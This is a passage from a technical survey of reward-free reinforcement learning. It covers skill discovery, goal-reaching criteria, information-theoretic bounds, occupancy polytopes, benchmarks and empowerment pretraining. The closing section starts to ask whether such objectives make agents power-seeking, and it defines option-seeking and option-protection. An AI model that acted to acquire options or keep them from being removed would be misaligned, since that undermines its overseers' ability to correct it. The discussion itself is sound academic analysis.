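Training can also set the centre of the Gaussian. In another experiment, the agent observed only a random linear mixture of its two position coordinates. The Gaussian was centred on Ao, where o is the observation and A is a learned matrix, and training undid the mixing up to a rotation or reflection. If a neural network replaces A and the variance can also depend on the state, the result is a continuous version of DIAYN. Ordinary goal-reaching and DIAYN thus differ in how much of the discriminator they learn.

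A more flexible discriminator can give a tighter bound, but early in training it may fit the agent's nearly random behaviour and produce a jagged reward. Spectral normalization, which LSD also uses, smooths the reward. In a task where a point moves in a plane, spectral normalization raised the discriminator's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.96 with 20 skills but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.78 with 50.

The connection also lets skill learning borrow hindsight experience replay from goal-reaching. This technique reuses an attempt that ends in the wrong place as a successful attempt at reaching that place. In the version for skills, called posterior hindsight experience replay, Choi and colleagues take the final state of a run, draw a skill from q(z|s) for that state, and train the policy as if it had been running that skill.

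They measured the effect in two ways. The first was the discriminator's accuracy in identifying the skill. For the second, they took target states from expert policies moving at various velocities, ran the skill that the discriminator matched to each state, and recorded the squared error in velocity. The table gives the results for the humanoid.

| Number of skills | Accuracy, DIAYN | Accuracy with relabelling | Velocity error, DIAYN | Velocity error with relabelling |
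|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.57 |

Relabelling made large sets of skills much easier to tell apart. But with 50 or more skills, the humanoid matched the requested velocities less well than without relabelling. This is probably because the discriminator can identify a skill by posture or some other feature, and then select a skill that matches the target state in that feature but not in velocity. Higher mutual information therefore does not necessarily improve performance on goals that a user defines by other features.

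### Goals that are images

Squared distance is a poor reward when goals are images, because a moving background can change more pixels than the object the agent controls. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) learned the reward instead. Their method, DISCERN, maximizes the mutual information between the goal image and the image the agent sees after T steps.

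A discriminator over all possible images would be very hard to learn. DISCERN instead keeps a buffer of past observations and draws its goals from there. After each run, the discriminator has to pick out the true goal from a short list that also contains K decoys from the same buffer. A network converts every image to a vector of length 1, and the probability of the true goal is

q = exp(βc_g) / [exp(βc_g) + Σ_k exp(βc_k)]

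where c_g is the cosine similarity between the final image and the goal, c_k is its similarity to decoy k, and β is K + 1.

Suppose there are three decoys. The final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and of 0.1, 0 and −0.2 to the decoys, so the goal's probability is 0.93. If the first decoy resembled the goal and had a similarity of 0.8, the probability would fall to 0.58, though the agent had done equally well. Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore use c_g as the policy's reward instead of log q. The agent receives it only at the last step, and receives zero if c_g is negative. This reward is less noisy, but it is no longer the variational bound.

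Things the agent cannot influence don't help the discriminator identify the goal, so the learned similarity should become insensitive to them. When a goal image contains these things, the agent tends to match the parts it can control. The agents learned to reach many different image goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment.

### Choosing which goals to practise

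The mutual information between goals and states is H(G) − H(G|S). DISCERN trains its networks only on the second term. The first term depends on which observations are in the buffer. If these all come from one corner of a room, the agent can do perfectly on its objective without learning to leave that corner.

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, raise H(G) directly. Drawing goals evenly from all possible states would maximize it, but nobody can list all the images a robot's camera might record. Skew-Fit therefore starts from the states the agent has visited and makes the rare ones more likely as goals:

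1. Pursue goals drawn from the current goal distribution and collect the states that result.
2. Weight each state by q(s)^α, where q is a learned estimate of how common the state is and α lies between −1 and 0.
3. Fit a new goal distribution to the weighted states, and repeat.

Suppose a robot has seen a door closed 90 per cent of the time and open 10 per cent. With α = −0.5, the door is closed in 75 per cent of the next goals and open in 25 per cent. If the robot reaches those goals, the split in the following round is 63 to 37 per cent. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.81 and then 0.95. With α = −1, a single round would give an even split, but errors in q would matter more, because a state whose probability q greatly underestimates would get an enormous weight.

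Pong and colleagues prove that Skew-Fit's goals converge to a uniform distribution over the possible states. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a policy with some chance of visiting every state, and visited states at least as varied as the goals. It also assumes that the logarithm of the learned density is positively correlated with the logarithm of the true density. With Skew-Fit, a real robot took about five hours to learn to open a door from camera images, without a hand-designed reward.

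The theorem concerns only the variety of goals, not whether the agent can reach them. In the example of the device that sends the agent to one of eight cells at random, Skew-Fit would make all eight cells equally common goals, but the mutual information would remain zero.

Kim and colleagues treat the choice of goals as a curriculum. In their framework, the discriminator determines the reward and the goal distribution determines what the agent practises. Campos and colleagues' EDL sets the goal distribution during exploration and then keeps it fixed. Skew-Fit keeps changing it, but only according to how rare each state is, even though some rare states are already easy for the agent to reach and others are far beyond its ability.

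Their own method, Value Uncertainty Variational Curriculum (VUVC), draws goals in proportion to

U(g) × p_visited(g)^α

Several networks predict how well the agent will do at each goal, and U(g) is the variance of their predictions. If three networks all predict 0.9 for one goal, U is zero and the agent does not practise it. If they predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for another, U is 0.06. DISDAIN's bonus also depends on disagreement between networks, but its networks are discriminators.

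Kim and colleagues prove that, late in training, this makes the entropy of visited states grow faster than it would if goals were drawn evenly from those states. One version of the result assumes that the agent always reaches its goal and that U is no higher for common states than for rare ones. Another allows failures but assumes that the method favours goals whose pursuit leads to rarer states. Over five random seeds, VUVC outperformed the other variants in every simulated maze and arm task, including those with images. The skills also worked on a real navigation robot without further training, and adding a route planner improved the results.

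### Three ways to reach a goal

All these methods assume that high mutual information goes with success at reaching goals. Modirshanechi and colleagues ask when this is true. The answer depends on what counts as success, and they distinguish three criteria for an agent that starts in s and receives the goal g:

- **Persistent goal.** The agent earns 1 − γ every time it is at the goal, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the probability that it is at g when the run stops at a random time, as in the discounted occupancy, except that the count begins after the first move.
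- **Exact timing.** Only the state after exactly K steps counts, so the return is the probability that S_K = g.
- **Opportunity window.** The agent must reach the goal within K steps, and only the first visit counts. If T_g is the time of that visit, the return is the average of γ^(T_g − 1), or zero if the agent is late.

Each of them can have a different best policy. Suppose the goal lies across a river, and the agent can either reach it in three steps by a bridge or try to jump across. A jump succeeds with probability 0.08 from the start and 0.10 from one step further on, and a failed jump sweeps the agent away for good. An agent that reaches the goal stays there. With K = 2 and γ = 0.5, the returns are as follows.

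| Criterion | Jump at once | Walk one step, then jump | Use the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.25** |
| Exact timing | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0 |
| Opportunity window | **0.08** | 0.05 | 0 |

The bridge is reliable but takes three steps, which is too long for the last two criteria. Under exact timing, arriving early brings no benefit, so the agent should walk to the better place to jump. With an opportunity window, the discount makes jumping immediately worth more than walking there first.

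Such conflicts disappear under some conditions. In deterministic environments, the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If the agent can wait in any state and the window has no discount, the agent does best on both the window and exact timing by going to the goal as reliably as possible and waiting there. Otherwise, an algorithm built for one criterion may do badly on another. DISCERN, for example, rewards only the state after T steps, so it trains for exact timing.

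### Goal sensitivity

A policy can succeed at a goal without responding to it, for instance if it always goes to the same room and the user happens to ask for that room. Modirshanechi and colleagues separate the two with a measure called goal sensitivity. For N states, each equally likely to be the goal, it is

C(s,π) = (1/N²) Σ_{g,g′} [J(s,g,π_g) − J(s,g,π_g′)]

Here J(s,g,π_g′) is the return for goal g when the agent pursues g′. Goal sensitivity is therefore how much higher the return is, on average, when the agent pursues the right goal instead of a random one.

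For a persistent goal and for exact timing, the average return J equals the sensitivity C plus 1/N, because an agent pursuing any one goal ends up in exactly one state, and a randomly chosen goal matches that state with probability 1/N. With ten states, an agent that reaches its goal nine times in ten has a sensitivity of 0.8, while one that ignores its instructions succeeds one time in ten and has a sensitivity of zero. Maximizing sensitivity under these criteria is therefore equivalent to maximizing success.

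This equality fails when there is an opportunity window, because one run can pass through many possible goals. If the window is long enough and has no discount, an agent that visits every room succeeds at every goal, yet its sensitivity is zero. In general, a policy with sensitivity C has a return of at least C × N/(N − 1). The policy with the highest sensitivity, C*, may therefore fall short of the best return by at most 1 − C* × N/(N − 1).

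Under exact timing, goal sensitivity is also directly linked to empowerment. In a deterministic environment, Klyubin's empowerment over K steps is log(1 + NC*). On the empty grid of the earlier example, 61 cells are within reach after five steps, so 1 + NC* is 61 and the formula gives the same 5.93 bits.

### From information to success

For the first two criteria, there are bounds in both directions between success and the mutual information of the goal and the state. The relevant state is the one at the random stopping time for a persistent goal, and S_K for exact timing. In both cases, writing x for the average success C + 1/N, the lower bound is

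I(G;S′) ≥ log N − h(x) − (1 − x) log(N − 1)

where S′ is the relevant state and h is the binary entropy. It follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can be about a message that it usually guesses correctly. Here the message is the goal, and the observer guesses that the agent is where it meant to go.

For ten states and a success rate of 0.9, the calculation starts from log 10 = 2.30 nats. The observer's uncertainty about whether the guess is right subtracts h(0.9) = 0.33. When the guess is wrong, one time in ten, the goal could be any of nine others, which subtracts another 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22. The goal and the state therefore share at least about 1.76 nats.

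The upper bound for the same agent is 2.16 nats, reached when its errors leave as little doubt as possible about the goal. The observer is then certain of the goal 80 per cent of the time and has two equally likely candidates the other 20 per cent, which reduces the information by 0.2 × log 2 = 0.14 nats.

The bounds also work in reverse, giving a range for the success rate from the measured mutual information. With ten states, 1.76 nats means a success rate between 61 and 90 per cent. The range widens as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, 2.30 nats is compatible with a rate from 1 per cent to about 43 per cent. The lower figure describes an agent with ten perfectly distinguishable skills that can reach only ten of the thousand states.

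The upper bound on information, and hence the guaranteed minimum success, holds only if the policy is consistent, meaning that no other instruction works better for goal g than the instruction "g". Without this condition, an agent that always went to the wrong room in a predictable way would have maximal mutual information and no success. The condition is easy to meet with a trained set of skills by choosing, for each start state and goal, the skill that does best at that goal.

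For the opportunity window, Modirshanechi and colleagues replace the state with a list F that has one entry per state: γ^(T_g − 1) if the agent reaches it in time, and zero otherwise. They prove only that

I(G;F) ≥ 2C²

A sensitivity of 0.8 implies at least 1.28 nats of information, but high information does not imply high sensitivity. Suppose an agent can move freely between ten rooms and visits them all within the window, whatever the goal. It always visits the goal room first, then the others in the same order. The goal can be identified from the times of the first visits, which gives 2.30 nats. With γ = 0.999, however, the sensitivity is below 0.01, because going to the goal room first gains almost nothing. An upper bound on the information exists only under three further assumptions. The best skill-learning objective for this criterion remains an open question.

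### From goals back to skills

An agent pretrained on skills needs a rule f that assigns a skill to each goal. If the rule is deterministic, the goal and the skill share the same information with the state, so the bounds carry over. Each criterion then has a matching objective for pretraining:

| Criterion for later tasks | What the observer should see in pretraining | Bounds on mutual information |
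|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | State at a random stopping time | Lower and upper |
| Exact timing | State after K steps | Lower and upper |
| Opportunity window | Discounted times of first visits | Lower only, in general |

Pretraining can be useless if its objective doesn't match the later task. Skills that take different routes but all return to the same bench at step K maximize an objective based on whole trajectories, such as VALOR's. If the later task counts only the state at step K, the agent's sensitivity is zero, whichever skill f assigns to each goal. Skills trained on trajectories may happen to end in different places, but their objective does not reward this.

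Another loss arises when tasks use the skills unevenly. Pretraining usually draws skills uniformly, while f may assign most goals to a few of them. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each skill runs. If there are no more skills than the n values the observer might see, the mutual information in pretraining and in later use can differ by at most

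h(δ) + δ log(n²(n − 1))

Suppose two skills lead reliably to different states out of ten, and f assigns nine of the ten possible goals to the first. The pretraining objective is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the information in later use is only 0.33 nats. Here δ is 0.4 and the formula allows a difference of 3.39 nats, which is more than two skills can carry. The bound is therefore informative only when tasks use the skills almost equally. Even without the bound, adding distinguishable skills does little for later tasks that rarely use them. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring δ as a routine check.

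These results are theorems, with constructed examples but no experiments on trained agents. They assume that there are finitely many states, actions and skills, that the skill prior is uniform, and that each goal is a complete state. The main results also assume that all goals are equally likely. An extension covers other goal distributions, but its upper bounds require a stronger form of consistency, which in some cases no choice of skills can provide.

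The assumption of a finite state space matters most for robots. With ten states, an agent must reach all ten to achieve 2.30 nats of information. In a continuous space, skills that end micrometres apart can carry much more information, while the probability of hitting a goal exactly may be zero. Extending the link to continuous spaces may require stronger assumptions. Practical goals often specify only part of the state, such as a robot's location but not its speed. The objective should then measure how much the skill reveals about that part alone, as in DADS with x–y position.

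## What reward-free pretraining guarantees for later tasks

The goal-reaching bounds apply to tasks that reward a single state, but a later task may reward any of several rooms or penalize every state near a staircase. Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) use information geometry to prove that skills that maximize mutual information miss many of the policies a later task might need. Under strong assumptions, however, the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for learning an unknown task.

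### The occupancy polytope

The dynamics restrict how an agent can divide its time. Let ρ(s,a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. For every state s′, these shares must satisfy

Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a)

where p_0 is the distribution of start states. The left-hand side is the total occupancy of s′. The right-hand side adds up the runs that begin in s′ and the arrivals from other states. All these constraints are linear, so the achievable occupancies form a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions.

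Every point on the line between two achievable occupancies is also achievable, because the agent can pick one of the two policies at random at the start of the episode and follow it throughout. A single policy without memory can produce the same occupancy if it weights the two policies' actions by how often each policy visits the current state. For example, one policy has an occupancy of 0.3 in a doorway and always turns left there, while another has an occupancy of 0.1 and always turns right. The policy whose occupancy is halfway between theirs turns left 75 per cent of the time, whereas a plain average of the action probabilities would give 50 per cent.

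The expected return is the sum of ρ(s)r(s) over all states, which is linear in the occupancy ρ. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex, so every state-based reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Each vertex is also optimal for some reward. A set with one policy for each vertex would therefore contain an optimal policy for any state-based task. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no tractable algorithm that finds the smallest such set.

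### Which vertices become skills

Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the skills' occupancies from their mixture. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse its maximum when the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over policies. At the maximum, every skill lies at a vertex of the set of achievable occupancies, because any other occupancy is a mixture of vertices, and replacing it with separate skills at those vertices would raise the average divergence. Each skill is therefore optimal for some reward.

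The skills are also equally far from their average. If one were further away than another, running it more often would increase the mutual information. Any policy closer to the average than the skills are has probability zero, even if it lies at a vertex.

Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state environment in which only two skills remain. A simple example with three rooms works the same way. The agent presses one of three buttons and stays in the room where it lands. The table gives the probability of each room.

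| Button | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Counting only the time in the rooms, the three buttons' distributions over rooms are the corners of a triangle. If the agent uses A and B equally often, their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Each lies 0.31 nats from this average, so the mutual information is also 0.31 nats. C lies only 0.04 nats from it, so the optimum leaves C out. Using all three buttons equally often would lower the mutual information to 0.22 nats. If a later task rewards only room 3, however, C is the best choice and yields twice as much reward as A or B, the two learned skills.

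The same reasoning limits MISL to at most |S| distinct skills, unless more than |S| vertices happen to lie at exactly the same divergence from the average state distribution. Each skill adds one equation, which sets its divergence from the average equal to the common value. There are |S| unknowns: the common divergence and the |S| − 1 free coordinates of the average distribution, whose probabilities sum to 1. With more than |S| skills, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no solution.

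The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| vertices. With ten states and four actions, there can be 1,048,576 vertices but at most ten skills. A continuous z doesn't help, because at the optimum its infinitely many codes would map to the same few behaviours. Trying each skill on a new task and keeping the best can therefore give a poor result, even after perfect pretraining.

Eysenbach and colleagues also rule out two simple remedies. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit on the number of skills to |S| × |A|, but in an example with three states the skills still covered only three of the six vertices. The second remedy is to train a separate policy for each state–action pair to repeat that pair as often as possible. In another three-state example, none of those policies was optimal for a task that rewarded two of the states equally.

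### The best distribution to start from

The positive result concerns an agent that changes its state distribution to suit a new task. It starts from a distribution ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new distribution ρ*. The cost of adapting is

min over ρ* of { max over ρ⁺ of E_ρ⁺[r] − E_ρ*[r] + D_KL(ρ*‖ρ) }

where ρ* and ρ⁺ are achievable distributions. The difference between the two expected rewards is the regret, or how far the agent falls short of the best possible return. The KL term charges the agent for moving away from its starting point.

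Eysenbach and colleagues suppose that an adversary picks the reward after seeing ρ. They prove that the best ρ is then the average occupancy of the skills that maximize mutual information, and that the worst-case cost equals this maximum. The argument has three steps:

1. For a given reward, the cheapest new distribution is proportional to ρ(s)exp(r(s)).
2. The worst reward for a chosen target ρ⁺ is log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), up to a constant. The agent then moves all the way to ρ⁺, at a cost of D_KL(ρ⁺‖ρ).
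3. The adversary picks the ρ⁺ furthest from ρ. The best ρ is therefore the one whose largest divergence from any achievable distribution is smallest, and a classical theorem identifies it as the average that maximizes mutual information.

The formula in the first step can give a distribution that no policy achieves. The conclusion still holds because the agent can always move to ρ⁺ itself, which keeps the cost at or below the largest divergence.

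In the example with the buttons, an agent that starts from the average of A and B incurs a penalty of at most 0.31 nats, even for a reward that favours room 3. If it starts from A alone, the worst-case penalty rises to 1.46 nats, which occurs when the task requires B. Pushing the skills apart therefore makes their average a good starting point among all achievable distributions.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe this kind of adaptation as idealized. It is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes a distribution, here the distribution over states. A real algorithm changes the parameters of a neural network and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states the agent visits. The theorem does not count the data needed for this exploration. It also applies to adaptation that starts from the average of all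 the skills, whereas practical methods often start from the single best skill.

The analysis also assumes that each skill can have its own parameters. When all skills share one network, the network may be unable to produce some occupancies, and the learned skills may differ in number and position from those the analysis predicts.

### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues apply this geometry to each start state separately. If P(s_0) is the set of occupancies the agent can achieve from s_0, they prove that

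E_pot(s_0) = min over q of max over p in P(s_0) of D_KL(p‖q)

Potential empowerment is therefore the radius of P(s_0), measured in KL divergence from its centre q. The best skills all lie at that distance from q, and their average is q. Counting only the rooms, the radius from the start state with the three buttons is 0.31 nats. If each button always led to its own room, the radius would be log 3, or 1.10 nats. Ji and colleagues also extend the result to continuous state spaces, and treat the start states with the largest radius as the central ones.

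In the regret theorem, a larger radius makes the worst case worse, because the agent may have to move further to suit a new task. But a larger radius can also give the agent more to gain from choosing well. Ji and colleagues measure this gain by letting the agent pick one of its pretrained skills once it knows the reward. The skills do not change, so the measurement requires no idealized learning step.

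Each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states. If b is uniform over N states, the variance is N. With this scaling, splitting a state into two equivalent halves leaves the distribution of returns unchanged.

Let J be the expected return of the best skill, averaged over random rewards. A skill chosen without knowledge of the reward earns zero on average, so J is entirely due to the choice. For any set of skills,

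J(s_0) ≥ I(Z;S_+|S_0 = s_0) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The right-hand side is roughly half the mutual information in nats. The proof starts with an agent that can choose only between one skill and the average of all skills. The further apart their occupancies are, the more the agent gains on average from this choice. High mutual information guarantees that at least some skills have occupancies far from the average.

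The bound can be very loose. In small test environments, it became tighter as the agent's control increased and looser as the number of skills grew. If an agent can reliably reach any of 100 rooms, and only time in the rooms counts, the bound guarantees a return of about 2.3, while the actual value is about 25.

### When more information gives worse adaptation

The start state with more mutual information does not necessarily have the higher J, even given a lower bound on J. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample with two start states. The first has two skills, each of which always reaches its own room. The second has three skills, each of which reaches its own room with probability 23/30 (about 77 per cent) and otherwise ends in one of the other two rooms. The returns below follow from their probabilities and reward variances.

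| Start state | Mutual information | Guaranteed return | Actual return J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, reliable | 0.69 nats | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Three rooms, 77% reliable | 0.39 nats | 0.20 | 0.95 |

An agent that seeks empowerment would choose the first start state, but the second is better for an unknown task. Occasional errors sharply reduce mutual information, but they reduce the expected return only in proportion to their probability. The third room gives the agent another chance of a high reward, which outweighs the loss from errors.

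Part of the difference comes from the reward scaling, since the variance is 2 with two rooms and 3 with three. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the returns would be 0.56 and 0.55, and the ranking would no longer reverse. But raising the reliability of the three skills from 77 to 80 per cent restores the reversal, giving a return of 0.59 with only 0.46 nats of mutual information. The counterexample therefore still works without the difference in scaling, but with slightly different numbers.

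The bound relies on independent rewards, which can differ greatly even between neighbouring states, but in a continuous space, nearby positions usually have similar rewards. Ji and colleagues construct an environment with K skills that all end within a distance ε of one point. The mutual information is γ log K, but if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

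In the earlier example of a thousand skills that all end within a millimetre of each other, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains at most 0.001 if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre. A continuum of such skills would have infinite mutual information, but the gain would still be at most 0.001. This is a reason to reward distance, as methods such as METRA and CSF do, when the skills are meant for later tasks.

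**Uneven rewards.** Users care more about some differences between states than others. Ji and colleagues describe this with a covariance matrix Σ for the rewards, after scaling each state's reward by √b(s). The guaranteed return is multiplied by √λ_min(Σ), where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, or the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If that variance is 0.01, the guaranteed return falls to a tenth.

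Reward-free pretraining can have no benefit for later tasks, even when the learned skills have high mutual information. Suppose an agent can reliably reach any of K rooms, but every possible task rewards all the rooms equally. Choosing between the skills then makes no difference to the reward. Similarly, a robot's choice of skill would not help if its skills varied only its position and all later tasks depended on which objects it moved.

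### Data for every reward

Reward-free exploration, a line of work in reinforcement learning theory, provides another kind of guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues note that its algorithms use a version of goal-reaching to collect broad enough data, whereas skill learning produces a set of behaviours. With enough data, the agent can estimate the transition probabilities and, from them, the whole occupancy polytope. Once it knows the reward, it can search for the best policy by planning, without returning to the environment.

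The estimate works for any reward as long as it is accurate for every policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the estimated occupancy of every policy is within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the true one, then the estimated average reward of every policy is off by at most 0.05. The policy with the highest estimated average reward therefore falls short of the true best by at most 0.1, whichever reward the user chooses.

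Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for environments with finitely many states and episodes of H steps. It explores so that the agent visits each state that matters about as often as the dynamics allow. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes required for an error of ε grows as

|S|²|A| × poly(H) / ε²

where poly(H) is a polynomial in the episode length. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For 100 states, five actions and an error of 0.1, the expression without the factor for H is already five million.

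In the button example, such an algorithm would test button C as well as A and B, and so find the best choice for room 3. However, the agent has to learn about every state that could matter and plan again for each new task. The bound is of little direct use for a robot with continuous joint angles, because the robot has infinitely many states.

### Policies for every reward

Zero-shot methods try to avoid both planning and further training. They compute a task vector from the new reward and give it to a policy already trained to respond to such vectors. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes two families of these methods, one based on successor features and the other on forward–backward representations.

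Successor features, which APS also uses, let an agent evaluate all its policies for a new task without running any of them, but only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature records whether a robot is in the kitchen and another whether it is holding a cup. No weighted sum of these gives a reward of 1 for holding the cup in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. If a constant feature is added and all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit gives 0.75 for holding the cup in the kitchen and 0.25 for being in the kitchen without it.

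Forward–backward representations learn the features from the dynamics. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B. The product F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) approximates how often the agent will later visit s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. For a new reward, the task vector is

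z = E[r(s)B(s)]

averaged over the data. The predicted return of action a is then F(s,a,z)ᵀz, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value.

If the approximation is exact, the resulting policy for each reward is optimal, so the family of policies includes the vertices that mutual-information skills leave out. In practice, F and B have a limited number of dimensions, so they cannot distinguish every reward, and the data may not cover all the states a task depends on. The difficulty is then in collecting varied data and learning an accurate representation, rather than in choosing skills.

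Nauman and colleagues study a narrower form of zero-shot control that starts from a known task. The agent collects experience while pursuing that task, and also learns from rewards recalculated with different weights on components such as speed and energy use. After training, it can adjust its behaviour to related rewards without further learning. Exploring under several rewards made the agent easier to steer but lowered its performance on the original task. A task reward directs exploration from the start, so the study does not test reward-free pretraining.

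### Benchmark results

*URLB* measures how well a pretrained neural network performs after a short period of ordinary training on a task, which none of these theorems covers. A simulated walker has to stand, walk, run or flip, a quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm has to reach one of four positions. Agents observe either state variables or images. The benchmark reports scores relative to an agent that trained on the task itself for two million steps, twenty times as many as the pretrained agents get on the task.

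The original comparison covered eight methods and gave them all the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. They fall into three groups according to what they reward:

- **Prediction error or uncertainty.** These methods seek out transitions that their models cannot yet predict. Random network distillation is one of them.
- **Varied states.** APT and a similar method, ProtoRL, maximize an estimate of state entropy.
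- **Skills.** DIAYN, APS and the skill-based version of state marginal matching include a term for recognizable skills.

None of the eight methods solved the benchmark in 2021. Xiao and colleagues later found that CIC and SD3 scored far above APS, but CIC's reward is mostly state entropy, so its score is weak evidence about the value of recognizable skills.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal performance for agents that learn from images. It also notes a limitation of the benchmark, which is that the environment barely changes between pretraining and the later task. This makes the benchmark easier for methods that learn a model of the dynamics. Pretraining still helped in a test with visual differences and other disturbances. High benchmark scores therefore show that an agent can learn a new task quickly in a familiar environment,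 but they are weaker evidence for environments that differ from the one used in pretraining.

*An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* compares algorithms that reuse old data with algorithms that learn only from the current policy. Agents trained with reused data learned later tasks more efficiently, but those trained without it covered more states during pretraining, so coverage is an unreliable substitute for measuring task performance. The choice of mutual-information bound and the design of the discriminator also made a significant difference, so a low score for one skill method is not enough to determine whether its objective is at fault.

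### Pretraining on empowerment

All these skill methods maximize effective empowerment or a variant of it. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) instead use the empowerment of each state as a reward. They pretrain a single policy rather than a set of skills, then continue training it on a task.

The experiments use a grid in which an agent can move in four directions or wait. In a deterministic grid, they calculate empowerment from the number of reachable cells. When moves sometimes send the agent sideways, they use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure for computing channel capacity. Both calculations require known dynamics.

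With a long horizon, an agent can reach nearly every cell from anywhere, so all cells have almost the same empowerment and the reward gives no direction. At 32 steps, this had happened over most of the grid. Schneider and colleagues therefore add up the empowerment for many horizons:

E_λ(s) = Σ_k λ^k E_{k+1}(s), with k running from 0 to the episode length

where E_n is the n-step empowerment and λ is 0.95. On a large empty grid, one, two and three steps reach 5, 13 and 25 cells from the middle, and 3, 6 and 10 cells from a corner. The first three terms of the sum come to 10.0 bits in the middle and 7.0 in the corner. Short horizons thus preserve the difference even when the longest ones are uninformative. Performance on later tasks depended strongly on the horizon when there was only one, but hardly at all on λ.

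Schneider and colleagues compared two kinds of pretrained policy. A capacity-achieving policy chooses actions with the probabilities that maximize mutual information in each state. Schneider and colleagues identify this policy with the optimal initialization from Eysenbach and colleagues' regret theorem. A capacity-maximizing policy moves toward states with high empowerment. They then trained each policy separately on every possible goal in the grid, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

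Both learned faster than an untrained policy, and the capacity-maximizing one learned fastest. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible reward and an exact step in the space of state distributions, whereas the experiment measured average performance over all goals with a practical algorithm. A plausible explanation is that states with high empowerment lie near the middle of the grid, where a random goal is closer on average. If most goals were in one corner, the advantage could disappear.

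The benefit also varied with the algorithm used for the later task:

| Algorithm | Effect of pretraining in the deterministic grid |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Faster learning, but a smaller gain |
| PPO | No clear improvement |
| DQN | Faster learning and a better final result, though the difference was fairly small |

Baselines and actor-critic methods both reduce the noise in policy-gradient updates, and PPO is a more advanced actor-critic algorithm. DQN learns the value of each action instead of a separate policy. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly makes learning less noisy, so algorithms that already control noise well would gain less from it.

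The task setup could also explain the pattern. REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their location and trained on one fixed goal at a time. PPO and DQN agents saw an image that included the goal, and the goal changed between episodes. The experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of the algorithm. In the grid with random sideways moves, pretraining on five-step empowerment helped REINFORCE as well. Schneider and colleagues did not test any environment larger than a grid, and they leave efficient estimation at scale to future work.

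## Whether these objectives make agents acquire power and keep options open

The policy that Schneider and colleagues pretrained on empowerment moves towards states with many options because its reward is highest there. Skill learning has no such reward, but it too leaves the agent able to do more than before. Either result might be called "power-seeking", which can mean any of three things:

- **Capability.** The agent becomes able to bring about many different outcomes.
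- **Option-seeking.** The agent goes to states from which many outcomes are still possible.
- **Option-protection.** The agent acts to prevent the loss of those possibilities.

### A pit and a hall

An agent makes two moves. Going left from the start drops it into a pit with no exit, and going right takes it to a hall. In the hall, it can stay or go through one of seven one-way doors, each leading to a different room with no exit. After two moves, the agent is therefore in one of nine places: the pit, the hall or one of the seven rooms.

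Suppose the agent has nine equally likely skills, and the observer sees only the final place. The mutual information reaches its maximum, log₂ 9 or about 3.17 bits, when each skill ends in a different place. One skill then enters the pit, one stays in the hall, and seven go through the doors. The agent has become more capable, since a user can send it to any of the nine places by selecting a skill. But eight of the nine skills end where the agent has no choices left, and each contributes as much to the objective as the skill that stays in the hall.

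If the discriminator scores every state, as in DIAYN, the skill that goes to the dead end even gets the highest reward. This pit skill gets 3.17 bits after each move, because no other skill goes to the pit. A door skill gets 0 bits in the hall, which it shares with seven other skills, and 3.17 bits in its own room, for an average of 1.58. The skill that stays in the hall averages 1 bit. Training does not push the other skills into the pit, because the discriminator would classify them as the pit skill there and their reward would be low.

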